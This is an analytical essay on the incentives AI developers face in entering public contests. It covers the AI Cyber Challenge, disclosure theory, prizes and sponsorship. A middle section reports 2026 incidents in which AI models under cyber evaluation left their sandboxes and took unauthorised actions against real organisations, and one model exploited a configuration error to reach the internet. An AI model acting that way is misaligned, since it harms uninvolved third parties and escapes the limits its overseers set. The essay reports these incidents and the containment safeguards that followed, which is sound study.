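The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

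The ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. Trail of Bits' system stopped after the third of seven phases and Theori's after the fourth, and Team Atlanta built most of its lead after its rivals had failed. To see how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues tried simpler tools on the same flaws. A fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes, found 34 of the 63 flaws. Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, patched 33 when the researchers gave it proof of each flaw. They concluded that a system that reliably applied just these basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

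However, the finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, mostly because the language models could understand code, according to the study. Patching was less reliable. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed the automatic checks. The two leading teams did better, with patch accuracy of about 84% and 79%.

### What the suppliers gained and avoided

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 per team. The total of $1.05 million was about an eighth of the final's prize money. For the semifinal, each company had given every team $5,000.

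DARPA's figures imply that each finalist had $150,000 in credits, but Zhang and colleagues put the amount at $50,000. They may be counting only the scored round, since the practice rounds had their own budgets. Five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their model budget, and the heaviest user, Team Atlanta, used 59%. Unused credits cost a supplier nothing, so the companies probably spent much less than the stated amount.

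In return, DARPA named them as partners in a project to protect hospitals and utilities. The contest also gave skilled security teams a reason to build on commercial models. Two teams fine-tuned open models, but only one used its fine-tuned model in the final. Every finalist had agreed to release its system as open source, and anyone who adopts one will probably need to pay for a model to run it. At least five of the systems can send requests to several companies' models, so their users are not tied to one supplier.

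Supplying credits also let the companies avoid a public comparison, because the scoreboard ranked teams, whose systems combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools. Zhang and colleagues found it inherently difficult to attribute success to any one technique. Trail of Bits came second while deliberately avoiding high-end reasoning models. That result was awkward for companies that sell such models, though few people outside the contest would have noticed it.

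A developer with its own entry would have risked failing for reasons unrelated to its model. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proving flaws, but a bug in its patch submission left it near the bottom overall. Lacrosse's system crashed after using up its computing resources. A leading AI company with 9.6 points would have struggled to convince the public that its model was fine. The contest's rules would also have required it to publish the system it had built around that model.

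### From public testing to pre-release testing

Several leading companies had already let people test their models at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023. In a White House-backed public exercise, attendees tried to make the companies' chatbots give false, biased or harmful answers. The companies did not have to build anything for a contest, and successful attacks mostly produced bad text.

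By 2026, outside testers were examining whether unreleased models could carry out a cyberattack on their own. One was Irregular, an Israeli start-up with about 45 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, the firm typically tells a model to attack a target inside a sandbox, an isolated set of computers. Irregular then scores the attempt and recommends safeguards before the model is released. Testers often switch off some of a model's existing safeguards to find out what the underlying model can do.

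### Why testing stopped in July 2026

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data. In response, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs on July 23. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding runs in which its model Claude might have reached the internet.

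By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces them to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online.

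The same fault affected OpenAI, Meta and Google, and Irregular paused the evaluations involved. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers in late July, although Google's case became public only in September. Constantin argues that the incidents concern supplier management rather than model capability, because they stem from one faulty test environment and not from four companies losing control of their models.

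That is a fair reading of Irregular's tests, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar problem without any such mistake. It had deliberately connected its test to the internet so that the models could work more like real attackers. AISI found that an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on July 28. It ended the tests and, later that day, disabled all users' access to the models it had been testing, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

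Anthropic's six runs amount to a low rate, about one in 23,500, but testers may run cyber evaluations thousands of times. At that rate, another 10,000 runs would have had about a 35% chance of producing at least one more break-in. This assumes the runs are independent, which is only roughly true, since four of the six came from one scenario and hit the same organisation. Still, a company that didn't yet know which test environments were faulty had good reason to stop all of them.

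### Anthropic's conditions for restarting

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) put more of the blame on the models, which may have explained away evidence that their targets were real and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. This makes restarting outside testing harder to justify, because a testing firm can cut off a model's internet access but cannot retrain it.

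Anthropic's post, dated August 31, announced that external cyber evaluations of pre-release models had resumed. Internal ones had stopped only briefly. Anthropic did not say when the external evaluations resumed, but they were paused for at most 39 days. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* says that the external pause lasted "several weeks", but Anthropic used that phrase for a separate pause in part of its training.

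Anthropic now asks any organisation that tests a pre-release model with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices:

1. Keep the test offline by default, and verify the connection settings before each evaluation.
2. Before the real runs, have the model try to break out of the sandbox while people watch closely.
3. Check that the task is solvable.
4. Tell the model explicitly what it may and may not access.
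5. Monitor each run as it happens, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

The Indian Express reports that Irregular sometimes gives a model an impossible task and scores the techniques it tries. The requirement that tasks be solvable rules this out. Anthropic is concerned that a model with no legitimate way to finish will look for another way, perhaps outside the test. Live monitoring and repeated escape tests also require money and staff that small testing firms and academic groups may struggle to provide.

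Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, and others argue that some models need controlled internet access during testing, because a test must resemble a real attack to measure what a model can do. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) notes that this would be a major change for an industry that has isolated its sandboxes for a generation. Anthropic is open to exceptions to offline testing if it and the tester can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its permitted area, which seems a sensible minimum after AISI's experience.

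### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

On August 4, OpenAI promised to review its outside testing, including how it handles requests for internet access and lowered safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). Two weeks later it said it had paused some model training after the Hugging Face incident. Smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also wrote that stricter security in its research environments had caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research.

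In September, OpenAI imposed a much broader pause, halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It is unclear whether the halt also applied to outside testers who already had access to the models.

Reports differ on when this happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed work on October 1 after an 11-day pause, which puts the start of the pause at about September 20.

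During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed, and OpenAI barred internet access during frontier training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then restarted internal use of its frontier models and reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. It is unclear from the announcement whether or when evaluations by outside firms resumed.

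Contests using released models continued. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted systems to First Proof's October round. Anthropic's new conditions do not apply to customers who use models with their normal safeguards.

### Harm to organisations outside the test

A cyber test that goes wrong can harm an organisation that never agreed to take part, whereas a developer that does badly in a mathematics or programming contest loses only some staff time and perhaps some reputation. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, although that figure comes from a broad review and isn't limited to outside tests.

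In August, Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that major questions about liability and disclosure were still unanswered. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that a mainstream cybersecurity company could face lawsuits and possibly regulatory action for similar mistakes, according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*.

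A developer that hires an outside firm also relies on equipment it may be unable to inspect. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that contracts should cover the tester's infrastructure as well as the individual test. If the tester found a fault months later, it could then tell customers which runs were affected. A record of the affected runs would have been useful in July, when Anthropic had to search more than 141,000 runs, but it would only help trace harm afterward.

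Developers cannot easily give up outside tests to avoid these risks, because they need the results to choose safeguards and some have promised to allow outside evaluation. Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI's ability to carry out attacks, told The Indian Express that firms like Irregular were necessary but that testers needed better safeguards.

The AI Cyber Challenge had kept the risk to outsiders low. Each system ran in an isolated network that reached only the contest's own interface, the language models and the components needed to build the software. Teams earned more points for repairing flaws than for any other task, and the organisers arranged private disclosure of the real flaws. Such a contest is safer for a developer to support, but it provides little evidence of how dangerous a model would be if an attacker used it, which is what Irregular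 and AISI were trying to measure.

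## When entering a contest pays for a developer

Team Atlanta won $4 million in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, far more than a winner gets at AtCoder or ARC Prize. A company with a run rate of $47 billion, a little below OpenAI's in September 2026, takes in $4 million about every 45 minutes. At the $81 billion rate Anthropic disclosed a month later, that takes 26 minutes. Revenue isn't profit, but the prize also looks small compared with the staff time needed to win it, since Anthropic takes in about $5.5 million a month for every ten employees.

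Cash is therefore not the motive for a frontier developer. Publicity, recruitment, customers, investors and learning about the model are more likely motives. These are reasons to want a good result, but a company can often get one by running the problems itself. It is harder to explain why it would let an organiser measure and publish the result.

### What a good result is worth

The best evidence on publicity and recruitment is still TechCrunch's report on the 2025 mathematics olympiad, carried by BusinessGhana, which linked hiring to being seen as ahead. The link is a journalist's judgement, and the report doesn't show how many researchers joined a company because of a contest.

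Some data exists on how much a high rank matters to customers, though it comes from a leaderboard, not a contest. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) assumes that a developer benefits only from coming first in a ranking it cares about, which could be as narrow as open-weight models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) assumes instead that a developer benefits from every comparison it wins, whatever its final rank.

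Customers' behaviour fits the second assumption better. Raman and colleagues matched Arena scores with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the Arena's leader handled 70% of the text. By the Arena's formula, a model 150 points behind would lose to the leader about 70% of the time, so customers apparently use many models that would usually lose to the leader. However, OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and some of its traffic comes from software that picks a model automatically. The same qualities may also make a model rank high and sell well, without the rank causing the sales.

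First place also means less than it used to. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the Arena's leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. A developer that trailed by 10 more points in a category typically gained 4.8 more points there with its next release. When scores are this close, the order depends more on luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) warns buyers that if they choose by raw rank, they are relying on an order that isn't settled.

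There is less evidence about investors. ARC Prize mentions fundraising only in connection with early-stage start-ups. Anthropic's investors could read its quarterly revenue in its share filing, and they probably learned more about the business from that than from any contest score.

A developer can also learn about its model from a contest. Researchers at OpenAI and Google told TechCrunch that their olympiad results were a breakthrough in reasoning on problems whose answers a computer cannot easily check. But a developer can learn most of the same things by running its model privately on the same problems. It learns more by entering only if the organiser has something it can't easily get elsewhere, such as First Proof's referees or CASP's unpublished structures.

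### What entry costs beyond a private run

Staff time and computing are the most visible costs of entering a contest, but OpenAI's olympiad self-test required them too. For a developer choosing between entering and testing itself, only the extra costs of entering matter.

Agreeing on a contest's conditions takes work. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's olympiad project, told TechCrunch that the company had been working with the organisers since the previous year. A contest's format can also pull researchers away from their own plans, which is why OpenAI turned down the olympiad's formal version.

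Waiting for the organiser is another drawback. A leading model typically stays on top of Epoch AI's index for seven weeks, so a week's delay uses up a seventh of that time.

What a developer must disclose varies much more between contests, from almost nothing on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard to the model itself in its prize competition.

The harm from losing in public is the hardest factor to estimate. OpenAI returned to AtCoder the year after losing to Przemysław Dębiak, so that loss evidently did little harm. Losing to a direct rival could be worse than losing to a human contestant, because customers can switch to the rival's model.

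### A small model of the choice

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It has five quantities:

- q is the chance of winning, or at least of getting a result good enough to advertise.
- W is the value of a win that the public believes.
- L is the cost of a public loss.
- d is the share of W that the developer keeps if it announces a successful self-test instead.
- C is the extra cost of entry.

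A developer that enters can expect qW − (1−q)L − C. A developer that tests itself and publishes only a success can expect qdW, because nobody hears about a failure. Entry is therefore better when

q(1−d)W > (1−q)L + C

The left side is the value that an organiser's confirmation adds to a win. The right side is the expected harm from losing in public, plus the extra cost of entry.

Suppose q = 0.8, W = 10, L = 5 and C = 0. If the public believes self-tests almost as readily as official results (d = 0.9), the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 1. The developer does better to test itself, even though it has an 80% chance of winning and entry is free. If the public gives a self-test only half the credit (d = 0.5), the left side rises to 4 and the developer does better to enter. The two choices are equally good at d = 0.875.

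The result depends heavily on d, which rivals can try to lower. Luong told TechCrunch that an evaluation not based on the olympiad's marking guideline "could not make any claim about gold-medal level". If readers had agreed, OpenAI's self-test would have earned very little credit. TechCrunch accepted that Google's process was more rigorous but thought the debate might miss the more important point that models from several labs were improving quickly. OpenAI had also published its proofs and announced first, so its d was probably high. A company that published only a score could expect less credit.

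A developer can also lower its own d. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Anyone who remembers this will probably trust Meta's next self-test less. Under the model, Meta now has more to gain from an outside organiser's confirmation than a company with a cleaner record does.

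### Why silence should look like bad news

The model assumes that an unpublished failure does the developer no harm. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently gave a reason to doubt this. If a seller can prove at no cost how good its product is, buyers should assume that a seller who stays silent has something to hide.

Suppose that every developer has taken a test, that the possible scores are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, all equally likely, and that anyone can publish a verified score for free. The argument goes as follows:

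1. If everyone stays silent, the public assumes the average score, 60. Developers with 80 or 100 publish, because they are better than that.
2. The silent developers now have 20, 40 or 60, so the public assumes 40. The developer with 60 publishes.
3. The average among those still silent falls to 30, so the developer with 40 publishes too.
4. Only a developer with 20 is left, and the public correctly reads its silence as 20.

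Staying silent ultimately does not hide bad news, because others expect withheld information to be unfavourable. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) applied this reasoning to a salesman who withholds information about his product from customers.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back facts that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. He explained that outsiders often don't know whether the manager has the information at all. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that the same problem appears across this literature, in which full disclosure fails if sellers who have no evidence cannot prove that they have none.

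Suppose that half of the developers never took the test, that their scores would also have averaged 60, and that outsiders can't tell which developers they are. A developer that scored 20 or 40 can then stay silent and pass as untested. The silent group's average is (0.5 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 40) / 0.7, or about 51, so developers with 20 or 40 gain by staying silent, while those with 60 or more still publish. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) describes this pattern, in which companies publish good news and withhold bad. If only a tenth of developers had skipped the test, the silent group's average would be about 34, and only developers with 20 would withhold their scores.

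Real audiences may judge silence even less harshly than this theory predicts. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which senders withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the missing information unless they got repeated feedback.

To include suspicion in the entry model, let s be the cost of staying silent after a failed self-test. Entry is then better when

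q(1−d)W > (1−q)(L − s) + C

In the example with d = 0.9, entering is the better choice once s, the damage from silence, exceeds 1, a fifth of the damage from a public loss. Even mild suspicion could therefore lead a developer to enter. If silence is as damaging as losing (s = L), the risk of losing is no longer a reason to stay out.

### What developers report and leave out

Whether the public should trust a published score and whether it punishes a missing one are separate questions.

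Developers' published scores appear to be fairly accurate. Epoch AI compared eight developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with its own runs of the same models and found no significant difference for any of them. One of the eight scores came from a third party that the developer endorsed. Of the other seven, six were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average gap was 1.1 points, which is small enough to be chance. The comparison covered one model per developer and could not reliably detect an exaggeration of less than about four to six points.

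*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) is less reassuring, citing research in which outside evaluations often gave substantially lower scores than developers had reported. Both findings could be right, because an elaborate harness can help only a little on GPQA Diamond but a lot on other tests. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's finding that results depend heavily on settings that testers rarely disclose. Outsiders also disagree with one another. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

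The evidence on what developers leave out is more worrying. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks highlighted, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared for only one model. Even the most popular, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. Developers reported their own models' scores on 36 benchmarks that they had at least partly created, and OpenAI alone highlighted 10 of its own.

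Baack and colleagues conclude that developers choose benchmarks more to position a product than to allow comparison. *GardenBench* (2026) likewise says that developers customarily publish the tests that suit a model and withhold weaker results. But Baack and colleagues' counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. Their sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, which cannot all take the same tests as a chatbot. They also left out model cards, so a score missing from an announcement may be public elsewhere. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* observes that developers rarely skip the standard benchmarks for leading language models.

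A missing score can also have an innocent explanation:

- The test may be too easy to be informative. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no score for MMLU or MATH-500, which the best models have nearly mastered.
- The details may be dangerous. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that developers may leave out examples from chemical and biological tests for security reasons.
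- The developer may not know what its audience wants. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), this kind of uncertainty is one part of an explanation for why companies stay silent. A high score on a hacking test, for instance, might please a security firm and alarm a regulator.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to measure the overall effect of tuning and selective reporting. It compares models' estimated ability on two sets of benchmarks, nine recent ones that at least one of eight large developers had reported and ten that none had. Tuning models to the reported tests, or reporting only flattering results, should make models look stronger on the first set. They did look stronger, by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced similar differences. With so few benchmarks, the comparison rules out only a large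 effect. It is also better at detecting tuning than selective reporting, because a benchmark counts as reported even if seven of the eight developers left it out.

None of these studies measured whether developers lost customers because of a missing score. Developers cite different benchmarks in their announcements, which suggests that the penalty is small, since they would otherwise converge on a common set.

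Developers can't hide much by withholding a released model's scores, though, because other people will usually test it on popular benchmarks and publish the results, even bad ones. *Evaluation Cards* lists 213 results for GPT-5 on 118 benchmarks, of which OpenAI supplied only 27.

A contest is different because outsiders cannot test a model that the developer hasn't released, and they may not even know that the developer tried the contest. Nobody outside the companies can say whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic attempted the 2026 mathematics olympiad in private, which is the kind of uncertainty Dye described. I think developers therefore lose little from a missing contest result, and that s is close to zero unless people expected them to enter.

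### Rivals, near-certain wins and saturated tests

The table applies the first version of the model, without s, to situations that developers have faced. The numbers are again invented. "Gain" is the left side of the condition and "cost" is the right side.

| Situation | q | W | L | d | C | Gain | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong rival enters, and self-tests lose credibility | 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.75 | 2.50 | Enter |
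| A strong rival enters, and self-tests stay credible | 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.50 | Self-test |
| A near-certain win | 0.99 | 10 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.05 | Enter |
| A near-certain win, but entry is expensive | 0.99 | 10 | 5 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.99 | 2.05 | Self-test |
| A saturated test | 0.99 | 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.55 | Self-test, or ignore the test |

A rival's entry makes a developer less likely to win but makes a win more valuable, because buyers can use the result to compare the two companies under the same rules. It can also make a self-test less convincing, since people will ask why the company didn't enter too. The first two rows differ only in how much credibility the self-test loses, which is enough to reverse the developer's choice.

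OpenAI was the only frontier developer to enter First Proof's June round, and in October both OpenAI and Anthropic submitted systems. This fits the idea that one company's entry draws in another, but it is only one case, and entering took little effort because the organisers ran the systems. A rival's entry can only have this effect if the company knows about it in time. Google's official entry in the 2025 olympiad put no such pressure on OpenAI, whose Noam Brown told TechCrunch that the company didn't know the organisers were conducting a natural-language test with Google.

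When a developer is almost certain to win, the risk of losing hardly matters, and whether to enter depends on the extra cost. This matches OpenAI's behaviour at AtCoder quite well. It stayed out of the algorithm division in 2025, when its models weren't good enough, and entered in 2026 with a system that had typically solved earlier contests in under an hour. A developer that can test its models on old problems will tend to enter when they do well, so public entries probably make the models look more reliable than they are.

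A developer can also improve its chances by influencing the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that firms have an incentive to steer benchmarks towards their own strengths, and that this incentive is stronger when the stakes are higher and when outsiders can more easily influence the design. OpenAI's dispute with ARC Prize over harnesses is a mild example.

The third row of the table keeps W at 10, but W is unlikely to stay that high. Once everyone expects a company to win, another win attracts little attention and a loss becomes more embarrassing. DeepMind was in roughly this position at CASP after 2020. If W falls to 2 and L rises to 20, the gain from entering with a 99% chance of winning is 0.198 and the expected loss is 0.2, so even free entry is no longer worthwhile.

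On a saturated test, where all the leading models score near the maximum, a win does little for any of their developers, even if the organiser confirms it. The same test can still be valuable to a less established company. Indian models have their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, which leading US developers no longer report for their newest models. Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad were still news, and a poor result from either would have surprised fewer people than one from a leading developer. The model therefore predicts that as a contest gets easier for AI, the leading developers will stop entering before their challengers do.

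## Prizes, sponsorship and other ways to keep developers taking part

An organiser that wants the leading developers to keep entering can make an official win worth more to them or make entry cheaper. It can also test their models without asking. Governments can compel companies to let outsiders examine their models, though such an examination is not a contest.

### Money and medals

In the entry model, a cash prize of P that only official entrants can win adds qP to the expected gain from entering, where q is the chance of winning. An 80% chance of winning ARC Prize's whole $2 million adds $1.6 million, which is too little to sway a frontier developer.

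A medal works by making an official win more valuable to customers. Some of the best evidence on medals concerns farm machinery. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studies the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which gave 1,986 awards among 15,032 entries between 1839 and 1939. The society usually announced its prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the machines, some of them on working farms.

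The cash prize was only about a third of the sale price of a single winning machine. Makers complained in 1848 that even winners did not recover their expenses or lost time, yet they kept entering. Over the whole century, doubling the prize money in a category increased entries by about 7%. Doubling the number of cash prizes increased them by about 23%, while raising the average value reduced them slightly. Inventors apparently wanted a prize they could advertise and cared little about how much money came with it.

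The society might have offered prizes in fields that were already busy, so Brunt and colleagues looked separately at 1856 to 1872, when it rotated prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule. In those years, an additional gold medal came with 144% more entries and 16% more patents. Doubling the prize money came with 12% more entries and less than 1% more patents.

The medal figures are less reliable than they look because the society announced only 16 gold medals in the whole period and often offered cash in the same categories. When the researchers allowed for the cash, the 144% estimate fell to about 11%, too small to distinguish from chance. When they also allowed for the previous year's turnout, it was 89%. The effect on patents held up better, at 12%, but inventors may have patented more because they feared that rivals at the show would copy them.

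The society's judges protected the gold medal's reputation by withholding it. In 1877 they decided that no sheaf-binding machine was good enough, and a year later they awarded the medal to an improved one. Established manufacturers were less enthusiastic about the prizes, and some called them an "undue stimulus to competition". A leading AI developer has a similar reason for caution, because a respected contest lets an unknown rival show that its system is just as good.

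*Prestige and Profit* is less encouraging about prizes. It matches several thousand awards by the Royal Society of Arts with patent records and finds that inventors of commercially valuable items usually patented them instead of seeking prizes. That society at first refused to reward patented inventions, whereas the agricultural society accepted them, which may explain much of the contrast between the two studies. The difference also matters for contests such as ARC Prize's, in which entrants must publish their code, because a prize that requires winners to give up exclusive rights will mostly attract people who have little to lose by sharing.

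A cash prize can also fail to produce a winner. According to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, the agricultural society offered £1,000 in 1852 for a fertiliser as good as Peruvian guano at about £5 a ton, but nobody won the prize.

### How rivals affect effort

A contest with more entrants may get less effort from each of them. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested this with data from TopCoder, a site that ran programming contests roughly once a week. TopCoder split contestants into virtual rooms. All rooms got the same problems, but contestants competed directly only with others in their room. Most rooms had 15 to 20 people. The number varied largely because some people signed up and didn't appear, so the researchers could compare rooms of different sizes on the same problem.

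Across 9,661 comparisons, each additional contestant lowered a room's average score by about 4.6 points, or 1.6%. The best score barely changed. Facing more rivals discouraged contestants, but a larger group was also more likely to include someone who found an unusually good solution.

Which effect was stronger depended on the problem. Each additional contestant lowered the best score by about 5.5 points on problems with a standard method, but raised it by about 2 points on problems that combined several fields, where the right approach was less obvious. The average score fell by a similar amount in contests without cash prizes, and TopCoder's managers had noticed little difference in performance with or without cash.

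In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 2,775 TopCoder contestants and found that most did worse when rivals were added, but the most skilled did better.

If companies behave similarly, a crowded field won't necessarily discourage a frontier developer that has already entered, and might even make it try harder. But both studies measured people who had already signed up, so the results don't show whether a developer will enter. Those people also competed mostly in rooms of more than a dozen and had much less reputation at stake than a company would. The results are more useful for designing contests like ARC Prize's open competition, where nobody knows the right method and many independent attempts are an advantage.

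### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize offers more cash than most AI contests, but only for open work. XTX Markets, a trading firm, set up the $10 million prize fund to produce a publicly shared model that can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AIMO Prize's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024).

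The fund awards progress prizes for intermediate steps. The first, in 2024, used problems at the level of intermediate secondary-school contests. By the third, entrants had moved to larger open models. Deleted User 968128 (2025) reported in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* that the leading entry had solved 38 of 50 problems by December 1, 2025. According to the post, first prize was $270,000, and solving 47 problems would earn about $1.59 million. The post also described a limit on model size, roughly that of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

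The final result is less certain. Wizwand's *AIMO*, an unofficial list of benchmark scores, gives the 2026 winner 46 points. If that is right, the winner missed the larger reward by one problem. But the same list gives a score of 43 under another heading for the same competition, so neither figure is very reliable.

As at ARC Prize, the open-model rule keeps out the best closed models, but a developer can still contribute indirectly by releasing an open model that contestants adapt. Most developers cannot contribute even in this way to a contest that the fund launched in June 2026. It allows only three families of fully open models, OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus, whose makers publish training data as well as the trained parameters (AIMO Prize, *Big news! We launched a new competition*, 2026). Experts grade full proofs of six olympiad-style problems.

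A separate test of closed models would at least show how far behind the open ones are, while letting contestants keep their prize and developers keep their models secret. Independent tests on the 2026 olympiad problems already provide a rough comparison. In Cline's test, the open-weight Kimi K3 finished behind OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol but cleared the gold cutoff. If the AI graders marked those proofs fairly, Kimi K3's developer has largely met the fund's original goal for its own commercial reasons.

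The AIMO Prize therefore does little to attract frontier developers. It wasn't designed to, and its money probably matters much more to students, academics and small companies that need it to buy computing power.

### Sponsorship and model credits

Sponsorship gives a developer some of the benefits of entering without the risk of losing. OpenAI is now a "Diamond" sponsor of the International Mathematical Olympiad's association. It gave a year of ChatGPT Pro to every gold medallist in 2026 and to the winners of an award named after the mathematician Maryam Mirzakhani, according to IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* (2026). This lets OpenAI reach the strongest young mathematicians whether or not its model takes the exam.

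Sponsorship can make it harder for an organiser to attract entrants. If recruitment is a large part of what a company hopes to gain, and sponsoring the contest gives it access to the contestants, it has less reason to enter a model under somebody else's rules. An organiser could ask each sponsor to declare before the contest whether it will enter and whether it plans to try the problems in private. This would take the sponsor little effort and would make it easier to interpret a later failure to report results.

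AI companies have helped pay for FrontierMath's problems and First Proof's referees, and ARC Prize accepts free model credits for its tests. But a developer that expects a bad score can decline to give credits, and the organiser may then be unable to afford the test.

The usual safeguards each deal with a different kind of influence:

- Disclosure lets readers discount a result if they think the sponsor affected it. It works only if the organiser discloses the terms as well as the name, which Epoch AI at first failed to do with FrontierMath.
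- Recusal keeps staff with a personal stake in a company away from decisions about its results.
- Held-out problems stop a sponsor from training on the test, but not from arguing for a kind of test on which its models do well.

None of them solves the problem of an organiser that cannot survive without its sponsors. The agricultural society avoided this by relying on members' subscriptions and ticket sales, but its trials cost about £2,000 a year by 1878, and Brunt and colleagues give cost as a major reason why it later cut back on competitions. Its experience suggests that an organiser with limited money should spend it on careful testing before raising the prizes. Several small sponsors would also be safer than one large one, since the organiser could offend any one of them without risking its survival.

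### Registration, release dates and harnesses

Rules can make a contest's results more believable at little cost to the organiser. In 2026, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a contest for secondary-school pupils, added a track for AI models with several rules that the 2025 mathematics olympiad lacked. IOAI's *AI Model Track* (2026) invites open and proprietary models and ranks them separately from the pupils.

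Companies must register in advance, and the organisers give them the pupils' tasks at the start of each of the two individual rounds. The rules in IOAI (2026) bar companies from releasing the tasks before the organisers' own release date. Registration opened on June 1. The rules give July 15 as the deadline, but the track's web page gives July 27, so the organisers may have extended it.

Advance registration makes it harder to hide a failure. If the public knows that five companies registered and hears from only two, it can ask about the other three. This removes the excuse, which Dye's theory depends on, that a silent company may never have taken the test. But registration works only if the organiser publishes the list before anyone knows the results and doesn't let companies withdraw quietly. It also doesn't reveal failures by companies that never register and try the problems privately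 after their release.

A common announcement date makes a week's wait much easier for companies to accept, since the main harm in waiting is that a rival may publish first. A date agreed privately among only some of the companies gives an advantage to any company outside the agreement, as OpenAI's early announcement at the 2025 mathematics olympiad showed. Organisers would do better to publish the date and the names of the companies that have accepted it. They could also shorten the wait by publishing their own results as soon as the graders finish.

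ARC Prize promises to publish the results of every released model it tests. This makes a good score more convincing because the public knows that a bad one would also have been published, but a developer with doubts about its model may stay away. Even so, complete results from a few developers are usually more useful for comparing companies than results from many developers that publish only their successes.

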